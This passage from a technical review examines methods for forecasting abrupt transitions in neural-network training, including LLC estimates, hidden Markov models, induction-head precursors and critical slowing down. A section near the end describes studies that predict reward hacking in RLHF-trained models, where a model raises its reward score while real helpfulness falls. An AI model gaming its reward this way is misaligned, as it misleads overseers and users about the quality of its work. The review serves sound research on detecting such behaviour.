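where ℓ is the solution's loss and λ its LLC. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, including a constant. The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy receives the most probability, much as a physical system settles where its free energy is lowest.

The complexity term follows from the volume definition. With n examples, two solutions are distinguishable only if their losses differ by more than about 1/n. The probability of a neighbourhood therefore depends on the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. This volume shrinks as n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm, the complexity term, is λ log n.

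Now suppose that solution A is simple and solution B is more accurate but more complex. B has a loss that is lower by Δℓ and an LLC that is higher by Δλ. B's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n, while its cost in complexity grows only with log n, so B must win in the end. The switch comes when

log n / n = Δℓ / Δλ.

With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 5, the right-hand side is 0.002, and the equation holds near n = 4,170 (using natural logarithms).

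| Examples n | B's gain in loss, 0.01n | B's cost in complexity, 5 log n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B |

Nothing about A changes as the switch approaches. Its LLC is the same at 4,000 examples as at 1,000, so measuring only A would give no warning. First-order transitions in physics present the same difficulty, because the current basin can keep its shape until the system leaves it. Predicting the switch requires knowing the loss and the LLC of B, a solution the network has not yet reached. The estimator cannot supply that LLC, because it needs B's weights as its starting point.

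The prediction is also sensitive to errors. The switch would move to about n = 5,125 if the LLC gap were 6 instead of 5, or to about n = 4,730 if the neglected constant favoured A by 5. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, repeated LLC estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.2, nearly as large as the gap in this example.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compared the theory with a real pair of competing solutions. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of M rules. Such a network can learn a general method that works for any rule, or it can memorise the M rules and fit its training data slightly better. When M was small, the networks went straight to memorising. When M was between 16 and 128, they first approached the general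 method and then abandoned it. When M was 362 or more, they learned the general method and kept it.

The measured trade-off broadly fits this pattern. As M grew, the memorising solution's advantage in loss shrank while its LLC rose, overtaking the general method's LLC at about the values of M where the detour first appeared. But Carroll and colleagues estimated both LLCs from fully trained networks, after they knew which solution each had reached. The losses are easier to obtain in advance, because this task is unusually well understood and both solutions have exact formulas that one can evaluate without training anything.

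Above the threshold, the general method was never replaced, although a simple reading of the theory implies that it always should be eventually. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or needed more training, or that ordinary training may follow different rules from Bayesian inference. Another problem is that the LLC fell in three of the stages in the table above (LM3, LR3 and LR4), whereas the switch from A to B raises it. A network could also lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theoretical account of such stages is still missing.

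Even a perfect estimate that the switch comes at n = 4,170 would not give a training step, because n in the formula counts the examples that Bayesian inference has taken into account. Training time also depends on choices such as the learning rate and batch size. Carroll and colleagues argue that a similar trade-off between loss and complexity governs training, but they say its precise form is still unknown.

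### Running the LLC method during training

The estimate at each checkpoint uses only the current weights and a sample of examples, so a developer could compute it while the network trains. But in their tuning guide, Hoogland and colleagues choose the sampler's settings by searching on the final checkpoint and then checking some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimate diverge at earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a new run would have to use settings from a previous run, which might not suit the new one.

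The Gaussian process smooths the curve using points on both sides of each checkpoint, so the whole curve has the same kind of leakage from later data as the moving averages described earlier. During a live run, it would have only earlier points to use at the latest checkpoint, so the slope would be least certain there, where a live monitor needs it.

The rule for plateaus causes a longer delay. When the LLC curve flattens, nobody can tell at first whether it has reached a plateau or is only slowing down. The rule requires the slope to be smaller than at the neighbouring checkpoints, and this can happen only once the curve has started to move again and the next stage has begun. If run during training, the method would at best be an online detector that reports the end of one stage some way into the next.

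Detecting a boundary late could still be useful. In the language model, the induction heads formed during the stage that ran from step 8,500 to about step 17,000, so a detector that confirmed the first boundary within 1,000 steps would have done so with most of the stage remaining. But the slope alone would not have been enough to predict what would happen in the next stage, because the boundary at step 17,000 also met the criterion for a plateau and no significant change followed it.

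### Hidden Markov models of training

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model to find the stages. They summarised each checkpoint by 14 general measures of the weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted the model to the resulting sequences. The model represents a run as moving between a small number of hidden states. Each state has typical values of the measures, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present one. The list of states a run visits is then a simple map of its training.

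For each main task, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different random seeds. They rescaled every measure within a run to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, based on up to the first 1,000 checkpoints. They then used the Baum–Welch algorithm to adjust each state's typical values and the chances of moving between states until the model fitted the complete sequences well. To choose the number of states, they compared models on a held-out fifth of the runs, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

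On modular addition, all runs began in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3, and Hu and colleagues describe three routes between them. The fastest went directly from state 1 to state 3, with a drop of 1.68 standard deviations in the overall size of the weights. Slower runs passed through state 2 after a drop of 0.59, or through state 5 and then state 2 after a drop of 2.08. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it tend to converge later. When they added layer normalisation and reduced the batch size, the network learned about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared.

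Hu and colleagues also used linear regression to relate the share of checkpoints that a run spends in each state to the step at which its validation accuracy passed a threshold. For modular addition, the shares accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variance in that step. They state plainly that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps. The shares come from the whole run, including the part after convergence. A run that converges late has fewer checkpoints in the low-loss state, so its share of that state is already a strong indication of when it converged.

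Later measurements can also change the labels of individual checkpoints. A fitted hidden Markov model can give the probability that a run was in a particular state at a checkpoint, using either the measurements up to that checkpoint or the whole sequence. Suppose a run was certainly in state A at one checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it has a 5 per cent chance of moving to state B, from which it cannot return, and each new measurement fits B three times as well as A.

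After the first of these measurements, the probability that the run is in B is 14 per cent, because moves between stages are rare. It rises to 40 per cent after the second and 69 per cent after the third. A live monitor that required a probability above 50 per cent would therefore announce the change at the third checkpoint. After many more such measurements, the probability that the run was already in B at the first checkpoint is about 68 per cent. A retrospective analysis with the same model therefore dates the change two checkpoints earlier than the live monitor could have announced it.

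Hu and colleagues use the past-only probability to work out which measures matter most for each state. It would also suit a live monitor, but the rest of the method would need changes. The rescaling lets later checkpoints affect earlier ones, so its averages would have to come from previous runs. So would the states and the chances of moving between them, and training 40 copies of a large model is rarely affordable. Such a monitor could recognise a route that earlier runs had taken, but it would have no state for a kind of change that did not occur in those runs.

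Within those limits, the early forks in the map are promising. In modular addition, fast and slow runs separated soon after the network had memorised its training data, well before the slow runs generalised. Someone with a fitted model could test whether the past-only labels identify slow runs at that point. If they do, they would forecast when a known change will happen, which the regression on completed runs does not do.

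Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, applied the same approach to Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters to test whether changing the order of the training text creates new stages. They fitted one five-state model jointly to runs with different orders and found that the runs shared a sequence of states, while the order mainly changed how long they stayed in each. They trained on as many as 300 billion tokens partly so that they could fit the five-state model to complete sequences of stages. Someone watching a run in progress sees only part of the sequence and does not know how much is left.

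### Whether the stages are real

Both methods return stages whenever the settings allow it, so the existence of a boundary proves little. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect their result: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, ordinary or logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure runs without human judgement, so a researcher cannot move a boundary to suit a known event, though she can still choose settings that give convenient boundaries.

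The hidden Markov model has a more basic limitation, because it has to describe gradual change as jumps between states. Hu and colleagues trained 40 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and found that learning was smooth. The hidden Markov model still divided every run into the same chain of states, although the size of the weights kept growing across all the transitions between them. These boundaries are convenient divisions of a continuous process and are not training transitions in the sense used here.

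Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems that the boundaries mark real transitions, because if every run follows the same smooth path, any fixed rule will cut it at about the same places. Agreement does rule out random noise in a single run as the cause of the boundaries, which is a serious concern for the language model's late stages.

Matching changes in behaviour are better evidence. Eight of the ten stages that Hoogland and colleagues found coincide with identifiable changes in what the network does or how it works. However, they looked for these changes only after finding the boundaries, so some matches were likely anyway. A fairer test would fix the behavioural measures first, then check whether they change more often at the LLC boundaries than at randomly placed ones. The other two stages, LM5 and LR5, have no known matching change in behaviour. The network may merely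 settle during these stages, or the measures may have missed what happened.

Other measures of the loss landscape do not always agree with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss in the regression model, using statistics of its second derivatives, but these did not reveal three of the four boundaries. Their explanation is that the steepest directions dominate such statistics, while degeneracy concerns the flat ones. This is reasonable, but those three boundaries still need support from other evidence.

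In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) provide a more direct comparison. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers, and tracked both the LLC and the *circuit rank*. The circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it copies. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a lower circuit rank means simpler heads. Computing the circuit rank requires no sampling and avoids the LLC's tuning problems.

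At first both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, and during this stage both the circuit rank and the LLC fell. These two very different measures both indicate that the network became simpler, and the matrices show how. It did so without weight decay. The measures match only partly, because in the first hundred steps the LLC rose quickly while the circuit rank stayed constant. Urdshals and Urdshals used both measures to describe the stages, so this was not a blind test of boundaries drawn from the LLC alone.

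### Using the LLC in advance

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence for the LLC to be "largely retrospective". Researchers use it only after training has ended, to detect transitions and match them to known events. According to the review, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it occurs.

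The experiment would not be hard to design for a model as small as the one Hoogland and colleagues used. Researchers could use a few runs to choose the sampler settings, a one-sided smoothing method and the tolerance, then compute the LLC during new runs and record each alarm as it happens. One-layer models would provide the runs in which no induction circuit forms. The theory would offer little help in deciding what an alarm should predict, because the next stage depends on a solution whose loss and LLC researchers cannot yet measure.

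## Forecasting a named change from a known precursor

Forecasting is easier when researchers know which change to expect. They can study it in finished runs, work out which internal parts it depends on, and watch for those parts in the next run. This approach cannot predict an unfamiliar change, but it has produced forecasts with measured lead times, intervals and false-alarm rates.

### Progress measures for grokking

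Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the addition table. The network soon memorised these entries, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

They then worked out the algorithm in the finished network. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of wa, for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Later layers combine these values into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score built from the terms

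cos( w(a + b − c) ),

added up over the frequencies. Each term equals 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance.

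A *progress measure* is a quantity that changes smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues built two from the decoded algorithm. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, which measures how well the circular algorithm works alone. The *excluded loss* is the loss when only those five are removed, which measures how much the network depends on them. Both changed steadily while held-out accuracy was still low.

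With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The network builds the general algorithm during circuit formation. Weight decay removes the memorised answers during cleanup, and accuracy jumps only then. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages in two-layer networks, where weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final solution does not use.

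Nanda and colleagues used the measures to explain grokking, but the original measures could not have predicted it because they relied on a list of key frequencies taken from the finished network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in such networks, so someone watching a new run would have to guess which ones will survive. A looser measure could track whether any small set of frequencies is starting to dominate. It would still assume a circular algorithm, and the same paper notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for modular addition.

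### A date from the training settings

Researchers can also try to predict, before training starts, when a change will occur. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) do this for induction heads in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. (An earlier version by Aoyama and Wilcox was titled *Predicting the formation of induction heads*.) The three researchers trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each and also analyzed six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In their own models, they varied the batch size B (text sequences per training step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence).

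To date the event, they tracked the best head's induction score, the attention measure on repeated random sequences described earlier. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of this score and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. Across 35 models, the number of steps U until that moment was roughly

U = 575,000 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616).

Doubling the batch size makes the event happen after 23 per cent fewer training steps, and doubling the context size makes it happen after 35 per cent fewer. Model size made no significant difference.

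Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. Their cross-validation is more informative. They fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the other seven, and it explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance, depending on which models they held out. Individual predictions can still be far off. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the equation gives about 2,900 steps, against an average of about 3,200 over three runs. For C = 2,048, it gives about 1,900, against about 2,900.

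The head formed later with longer contexts in the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, but earlier here. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with results from a recall task. In ordinary text, a longer context supplies more tokens per step and more repeated token pairs, and they suggest that these effects outweigh the added difficulty of searching a longer sequence.

The equation gives a date even for a model that will never form an induction head, so its forecast applies only if one forms. None formed in runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and Aoyama and colleagues left those runs out of the fit. To study whether heads form, they ran a separate experiment with 60 models and semi-artificial text, varying how often a token recurs within a sequence (f) and how reliably the same token follows it as before (r). The boundary for forming induction heads was roughly r = 0.156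 × f^(−0.378), so if half of all tokens are recurrences, reliability has to be at least about 0.20. A developer could measure both quantities in a dataset before training on it, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted the boundary to all 60 models and report no test on new ones.

The equation for U takes only B and C as inputs, so it gives the same date for two runs that differ only in their random seed, even though the actual dates differ. When Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the date was between about 2 and 16 per cent. A developer could use the equation to plan a run, but would need to measure something inside the run to tell whether a particular seed will be early or late.

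### A date for each run

Howe looked for that signal in the previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the induction circuit's work into five steps, and this head carries out the first two. The precursor is therefore part of the circuit and has to form for the ability to appear by this route.

In public models, the previous-token score rises before the induction score, as expected. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, about ten times its baseline, while the induction score was still 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had jumped to 0.93. The precursor also came first in two generations of OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. But these models cannot show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds. All five Pythia runs shared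 a batch size and a context size, and changed at the same public checkpoint.

Howe therefore trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, plus the 15 blocked runs described earlier. The networks had two layers, except in five of the blocked runs, where they had one. They learned an artificial language with repetitions at varying distances. The event occurred when a network predicted repeated random sequences better by at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

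The event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rank correlation between alarm time and event time was 0.977, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.911 to 0.995. The alarm's median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time to the event, and its leads ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps. A rule based on the training loss reached the same correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it fired 25 steps after the event. Howe chose the loss rule's threshold with hindsight, which gave that rule an unfair advantage.

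The two rules can tie because rank correlation ignores the size of the lead. The precursor's correlation shows that most of the difference between seeds arises before the previous-token head forms. The remaining wait is nearly the same in every run. The slight improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict the event time (rank correlation −0.03).

Because the wait varied so little, Howe could attach an interval to each forecast using *split-conformal calibration*. This method measures the forecast's errors on one group of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of them, here 90 per cent. After calibrating on 15 seeds, Howe tested the intervals on the other 15. They had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 test runs. Without the alarm, an interval covering all 30 events would have to be 1,750 steps wide, so the precursor narrows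 the interval about sixfold. With only 15 test runs, the true coverage could be as low as 82 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs with new settings. The rule predicted that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell inside this window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and a less repetitive language, and in 9 of 10 runs with the original network and a new artificial language. The alarm did not go off in any of the six blocked runs, three for each test.

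### From a fixed lead to a ratio

Both tests left the overall speed of learning almost unchanged. When Howe instead halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the gap between alarm and event grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the batch size increased it by a factor of 2.35. A forecast that assumed a fixed lead of about 975 steps would have failed badly in those runs.

The ratio of the two times was much more stable. If a change in settings slows every part of training by the same factor, the gap grows but the ratio of alarm time to event time stays the same. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to the event, and the lowest and highest values were 73.9 and 89.8 per cent. Inverting these figures gives the multiplicative rule

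event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time,

with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time.

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,000. The rule predicts the event at about step 5,950, with a window from step 5,550 to 6,800. If learning is half as fast and the alarm goes off at step 10,000, the window runs from step 11,100 to 13,600. The fixed rule would have given a window from step 10,825 to 11,125.

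Howe found the ratio after looking at the 80 runs, then fixed the window and tested it on runs with a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the window, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time, and there were no false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only five events, the true coverage could still be as low as 55 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

The ratio rule's drawback is a much wider window, which spans 1,250 steps for an alarm at step 5,000, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. In the original 30 runs, an alarm at step 5,500 would give a window from about 6,100 to 7,480, nearly as wide as the whole range of event times. Someone who had already trained many runs with the same settings would learn little from such a window. The ratio rule is useful when the settings are new and nobody knows the time scale.

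Nobody has explained why the alarm should come at about 84 per cent of the way to the change. Howe offers only a hypothesis, that parts of the network compete for the training signal. The rule also depends on which step is counted as the start. Step 0 is a natural choice for a run that starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, much of the model's internal structure has already formed, so a ratio measured from the first fine-tuning step may mean nothing.

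### A language in which the precursor misleads

The blocked runs of the original experiment were an easy test for the alarm because previous-token heads did not form in them. Howe had expected these heads to form even in text without repetition, which would have caused false alarms. But the network could predict that language from the current token alone, so using earlier tokens would not have improved its predictions. The score never rose above 0.061 in those runs, well below the threshold of 0.10.

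Howe then designed a *trap language* to give the previous-token head another use. In this language, the token before the current one determines which set of probabilities applies to the next token. Looking back one position therefore improves predictions whether or not anything repeats. The first two designs failed. One language was impossible to learn, so forming the head would not have improved predictions, and the other was so rich that induction did not develop before training ended.

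In the final version, Howe trained ten networks that could not acquire induction. The previous-token head still formed in all ten, and the simple alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, so a developer relying on it would have wrongly expected induction. Watching behaviour alone also led to false alarms in two of ten runs, where performance briefly improved early on.

The fix is to require both signals at the same evaluation. The previous-token head shows that one part of the circuit exists, and a slight improvement in copying suggests that the network is beginning to use it for induction. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked trap-language runs or the ten original-language runs without repetition. In the ten trap-language runs where induction did form, the alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

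The repaired alarm requires more prior knowledge than the simple one. The developer has to know the circuit and also have a graded test of the ability that can detect a slight improvement well before the jump. Such a test is easy to write for copying, but it would be much harder for a behaviour such as deception, because a weak early version might not resemble the final behaviour.

### How far the result reaches

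Howe's experiments are the best evidence in this area that a training transition can be forecast in individual runs, but they come from a single-author preprint and cover one ability. The networks in the controlled experiments were tiny and learned artificial languages. The correctly composed alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. That is more blocked runs than most studies have, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, if the runs are independent).

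Scale is also a practical problem, because a developer of a very large model typically has one run, while Howe could train dozens of networks to measure the usual gap and dozens of blocked ones to count false alarms. Howe proposes that developers build a library of blocked runs by removing the training data an ability depends on. Small models might supply the calibration for larger ones, since model size had no significant effect in Aoyama and colleagues' equation, but nobody has tested whether Howe's ratio also carries over to larger models.

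The greatest limitation is that researchers already knew the precursor, because they had analyzed the induction circuit years earlier and learned that it needs a previous-token head. Barez and colleagues list two other abilities with known internal precursors. Circuits for recall form before a model acquires factual knowledge, and an attention pattern that follows sentence structure appears before grammar improves sharply. These cases establish the order of events, but forecasting from them would require the same work on lead times, intervals and blocked runs.

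### The reported forecast of reward hacking

Forecasting an unwanted behaviour would matter more to developers than forecasting copying. Barez and colleagues cite a model that predicts future *reward hacking* from training diagnostics with an AUROC of 0.82. In reward hacking, a model raises the score it is trained on while the quality the score should represent gets worse.

The figure comes from *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), a study of models about the size of GPT-2. The models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences, scores the answers. Abahana compared the answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, and counted an answer as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose between two checkpoints while a helpfulness score from an outside judge, a Claude model, fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920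 comparisons, or 6.6 per cent.

The predictor was a logistic regression that used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, so it forecast one checkpoint ahead. These measurements included the reward score, two judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, the answer's length and variety, and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. The predictor's AUROC was 0.821, but its precision was only 0.167. Abahana's figures imply that, in the 30 per cent of comparisons set aside for testing, it flagged about 180, of which about 30 were correct, and missed 8 cases.

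Abahana defined the failure in advance as a rule about two scores, and the predictor's inputs included earlier values of both. The test set was a random sample of comparisons, so the predictor had been trained on other comparisons from the same prompts and training runs. Abahana states that the result measures discrimination within this collection, not transfer to new prompts or runs.

In the published counts, reward hacking occurred in 14.5 per cent of comparisons under the most aggressive training setting and in none of the 512 comparisons from the reference settings. Ranking the comparisons only by the overall rate of their setting would give an AUROC of about 0.75. The predictor did not receive the name of the setting, but measurements such as drift could partly reveal it. Much of the 0.82 may therefore reflect which kind of run an answer came from rather than when hacking starts.

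Regression to the mean may also explain the largest coefficient. A high previous score from the Claude judge was the strongest predictor of later reward hacking, and a low previous reward score also predicted it. Both scores are noisy, so an unusually high judge score will tend to fall next time, and an unusually low reward score will tend to rise. Together, those changes meet the definition of reward hacking, even if the model has learned no new way to exploit its reward. Abahana used one judge score per answer, so the data cannot rule this out.

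Even without these problems, the event would differ from the transitions that Howe forecast. Abahana predicted changes in single answers, whereas a developer wants to know when reward hacking will become common in a run. *SimHack* (2026) covers forecasting this onset before training begins, and defines it as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts exploit the reward. The starting model's rate of hacking is not enough to predict the onset, because a model that hacks more at first can take much longer to reach it than one that hacks less. The same starting model can also reach it at very different times under different training settings.

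## Critical slowing down as a general warning sign

Howe and Abahana both had to specify a change before they could forecast it. A developer who does not know which change to expect needs a signal that precedes many different transitions, and critical slowing down is the best-known candidate. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in records of fluctuations, without a detailed model of the system. The mathematics is simple enough to show when the signal should and should not work.

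### How slow recovery shows up in data

Let x be a system's distance from a stable state. After a small disturbance the system returns at rate k, so a fraction e^(−kt) of the disturbance remains after time t. With random noise of strength s added, this is the equation that Boettiger and Hastings simulated:

dx = −kx dt + s dB.

Noise adds s² to the variance V per unit of time, while recovery removes 2kV. The variance settles where these are equal, at

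V = s²/2k.

The autocorrelation follows from the same equation. Noise that arrives after a measurement has nothing to do with it, so two measurements a time d apart share only what is left of the earlier disturbance. Their correlation is e^(−kd). With s held fixed:

| Recovery rate k | Recovery time 1/k | Variance | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 s² | 0.61 |
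| 0.1 | 10 | 5 s² | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 s² | 0.95 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers usually look for both increases because variance alone is ambiguous. Making the noise about 3.2 times stronger also raises the variance tenfold, but doesn't change the autocorrelation.

Autocorrelation depends on how often one measures. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, therefore convert it back into the recovery rate, k = −ln(ρ)/d, where ρ is the measured autocorrelation and d is the time between measurements. The estimate needs a lot of data. With 100 measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.04. If the recovery rate halved from 0.1 to 0.05, the autocorrelation would rise by less than 0.05, which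 would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

### What is universal

A *bifurcation* is a point at which a gradual change in a control parameter makes a stable state vanish or lose its stability. The commonest type in the warning literature is the *fold*. Near a fold, and after a suitable change of variables, very different systems all obey

dx/dt = μ − x²,

where μ measures the distance to the fold. For positive μ there is a stable state at x = √μ and an unstable one at x = −√μ. The two merge at μ = 0, and beyond that neither exists, so the system has to go somewhere else. The recovery rate at the stable state is k = 2√μ, which shrinks to zero at the fold.

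Since the recovery rate k satisfies k² = 4μ, a steady drift in μ makes k² fall along a straight line, and Ashwin and colleagues extend that line to estimate when the system will tip. Suppose k is 0.5 at time 0 and 0.4 at time 90. Then k² has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16 and will reach zero at time 250. Extending a straight line through k itself would put the event at time 450.

The law for k differs at other types of bifurcation. In the magnet described earlier, k is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature. The same holds for a *transcritical* bifurcation, where two steady states meet and exchange stability. Universality therefore means that systems near the same type of bifurcation share one equation but not its constants, so the theory gives no general value of variance or autocorrelation at which to sound an alarm. The equation also doesn't identify the state to which the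 system will go. It describes only one combination of the system's variables, which a given measurement may not pick up.

The shared equation holds only close to the bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues simulated three ways in which extrapolation can fail: the driver can change direction, the system can be too far from the fold for the equation to apply, and a different variable can become the slowest to recover. A trend can fit the data well for a long time without continuing to a tipping point.

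### The premises

The derivation assumes that a stable state loses its stability smoothly, the driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, the noise is weak and steady, and the observable responds to changes in the direction where recovery is weakening.

The driver must change slowly compared with the system's recovery, and this gets harder to satisfy as the event approaches. If the recovery rate k is 0.1, one recovery takes about 10 time units, so a window with 20 recoveries takes 200, and the driver must hardly change during that window. When k falls to 0.01, the same 20 recoveries take 2,000 time units. At the bifurcation the recovery time becomes infinite, so any driver that keeps moving eventually becomes too fast relative to the recovery.

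### Jumps out of a basin that is still steep

Ashwin and colleagues tested their method on the system

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + λ,

which has two stable states while λ lies between −2 and 2. It behaves like the magnet below its critical temperature, with λ as the external field. At λ = 0 the two basins are equally deep, and k is 6 in both. As λ rises, the recovery rate in the lower state falls to 4.0 at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 1.9, and reaches zero at λ = 2, where the state disappears.

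A first-order transition at equilibrium happens at λ = 0, before either basin has flattened. But a system with little noise and a slowly rising λ stays in the old basin until that basin has almost disappeared. Physicists call the point where the basin disappears a *spinodal*. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) uses this distinction to explain why ecologists expect warnings before abrupt collapses even though textbook first-order transitions have none. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how far past λ = 0 the system gets before it jumps, which depends mostly on the noise.

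If noise causes the jump, the average wait τ follows the Kramers–Arrhenius law from chemistry,

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier between the basins, T is the temperature or its equivalent, and τ₀ is a basic time scale. With a barrier five times T, the wait is about 150 τ₀. Halving T makes it about 22,000 τ₀. Under constant conditions, a system that has waited a long time is no closer to escaping than one that has just arrived. A forecaster could estimate the average wait from earlier runs, but nothing in the current run would announce the jump. As Boettiger and Hastings showed, the rise in variance found by looking back from such jumps is part of the jump itself.

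A researcher can still catch some first-order transitions once a *nucleus* of the new phase forms. In supercooled water, a small ice crystal of radius r changes the free energy by

4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g the gain per unit of volume. The total is greatest at r = 2γ/g. Smaller crystals tend to melt and larger ones tend to grow, so a crystal just above that size indicates what will happen while nearly all the water is still liquid. This is online detection of a transition that has begun, and its lead is only the time the crystal needs to spread. It also requires local measurements, because one crystal hardly affects an average over the whole glass.

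A structure in a neural network counts as a critical nucleus only if the transition nearly always follows once it forms. A half-built circuit may not qualify. With Howe's trap language, previous-token heads formed in all ten networks that could never acquire induction.

### Fast drivers and growth without a critical point

A driver can also tip a system without removing its stable state. If that state moves faster than the system can follow, the system may end up in another basin. The state remains stable throughout, so recovery from disturbances may not slow down before the system tips.

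A related problem arises when one transition drives another. Ashwin and colleagues studied a slow upstream system coupled to a faster downstream one. When the upstream system tips, it suddenly becomes a fast driver of the downstream one. If the downstream system tips during this upstream transition, any warning comes only on the transition's time scale, however slowly the original driver was changing. Neural networks may contain similar chains, because some circuits can form only after others have.

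The opposite error is to see a critical point where none exists. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, examine systems whose variables feed into each other unequally. Take two quantities:

dx/dt = −x + cy, dy/dt = −2y.

The recovery rates are 1 and 2 for every value of c. But with c = 10, a disturbance of size 1 in y produces a deviation of 2.5 in x before both die away. If noise of strength s acts on y alone, the variance of x is c²s²/12. Making the coupling c 3.2 times stronger therefore raises the variance tenfold, the same increase as in the table above, without changing either recovery rate.

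Looker and colleagues show that epidemic models produce this kind of growth without any bifurcation of their equilibria, and they want to use it to anticipate peaks and troughs in infections. The signal may still be useful for forecasting, but in these models it does not indicate an approaching loss of stability.

### Bees, roads and the climate

Three lines of research test the method outside idealised models. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Models of colony dynamics predicted a transcritical bifurcation, so a colony should in principle recover more slowly from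 disturbances before it collapses.

The measured trends did not separate the two groups:

| Trend used | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

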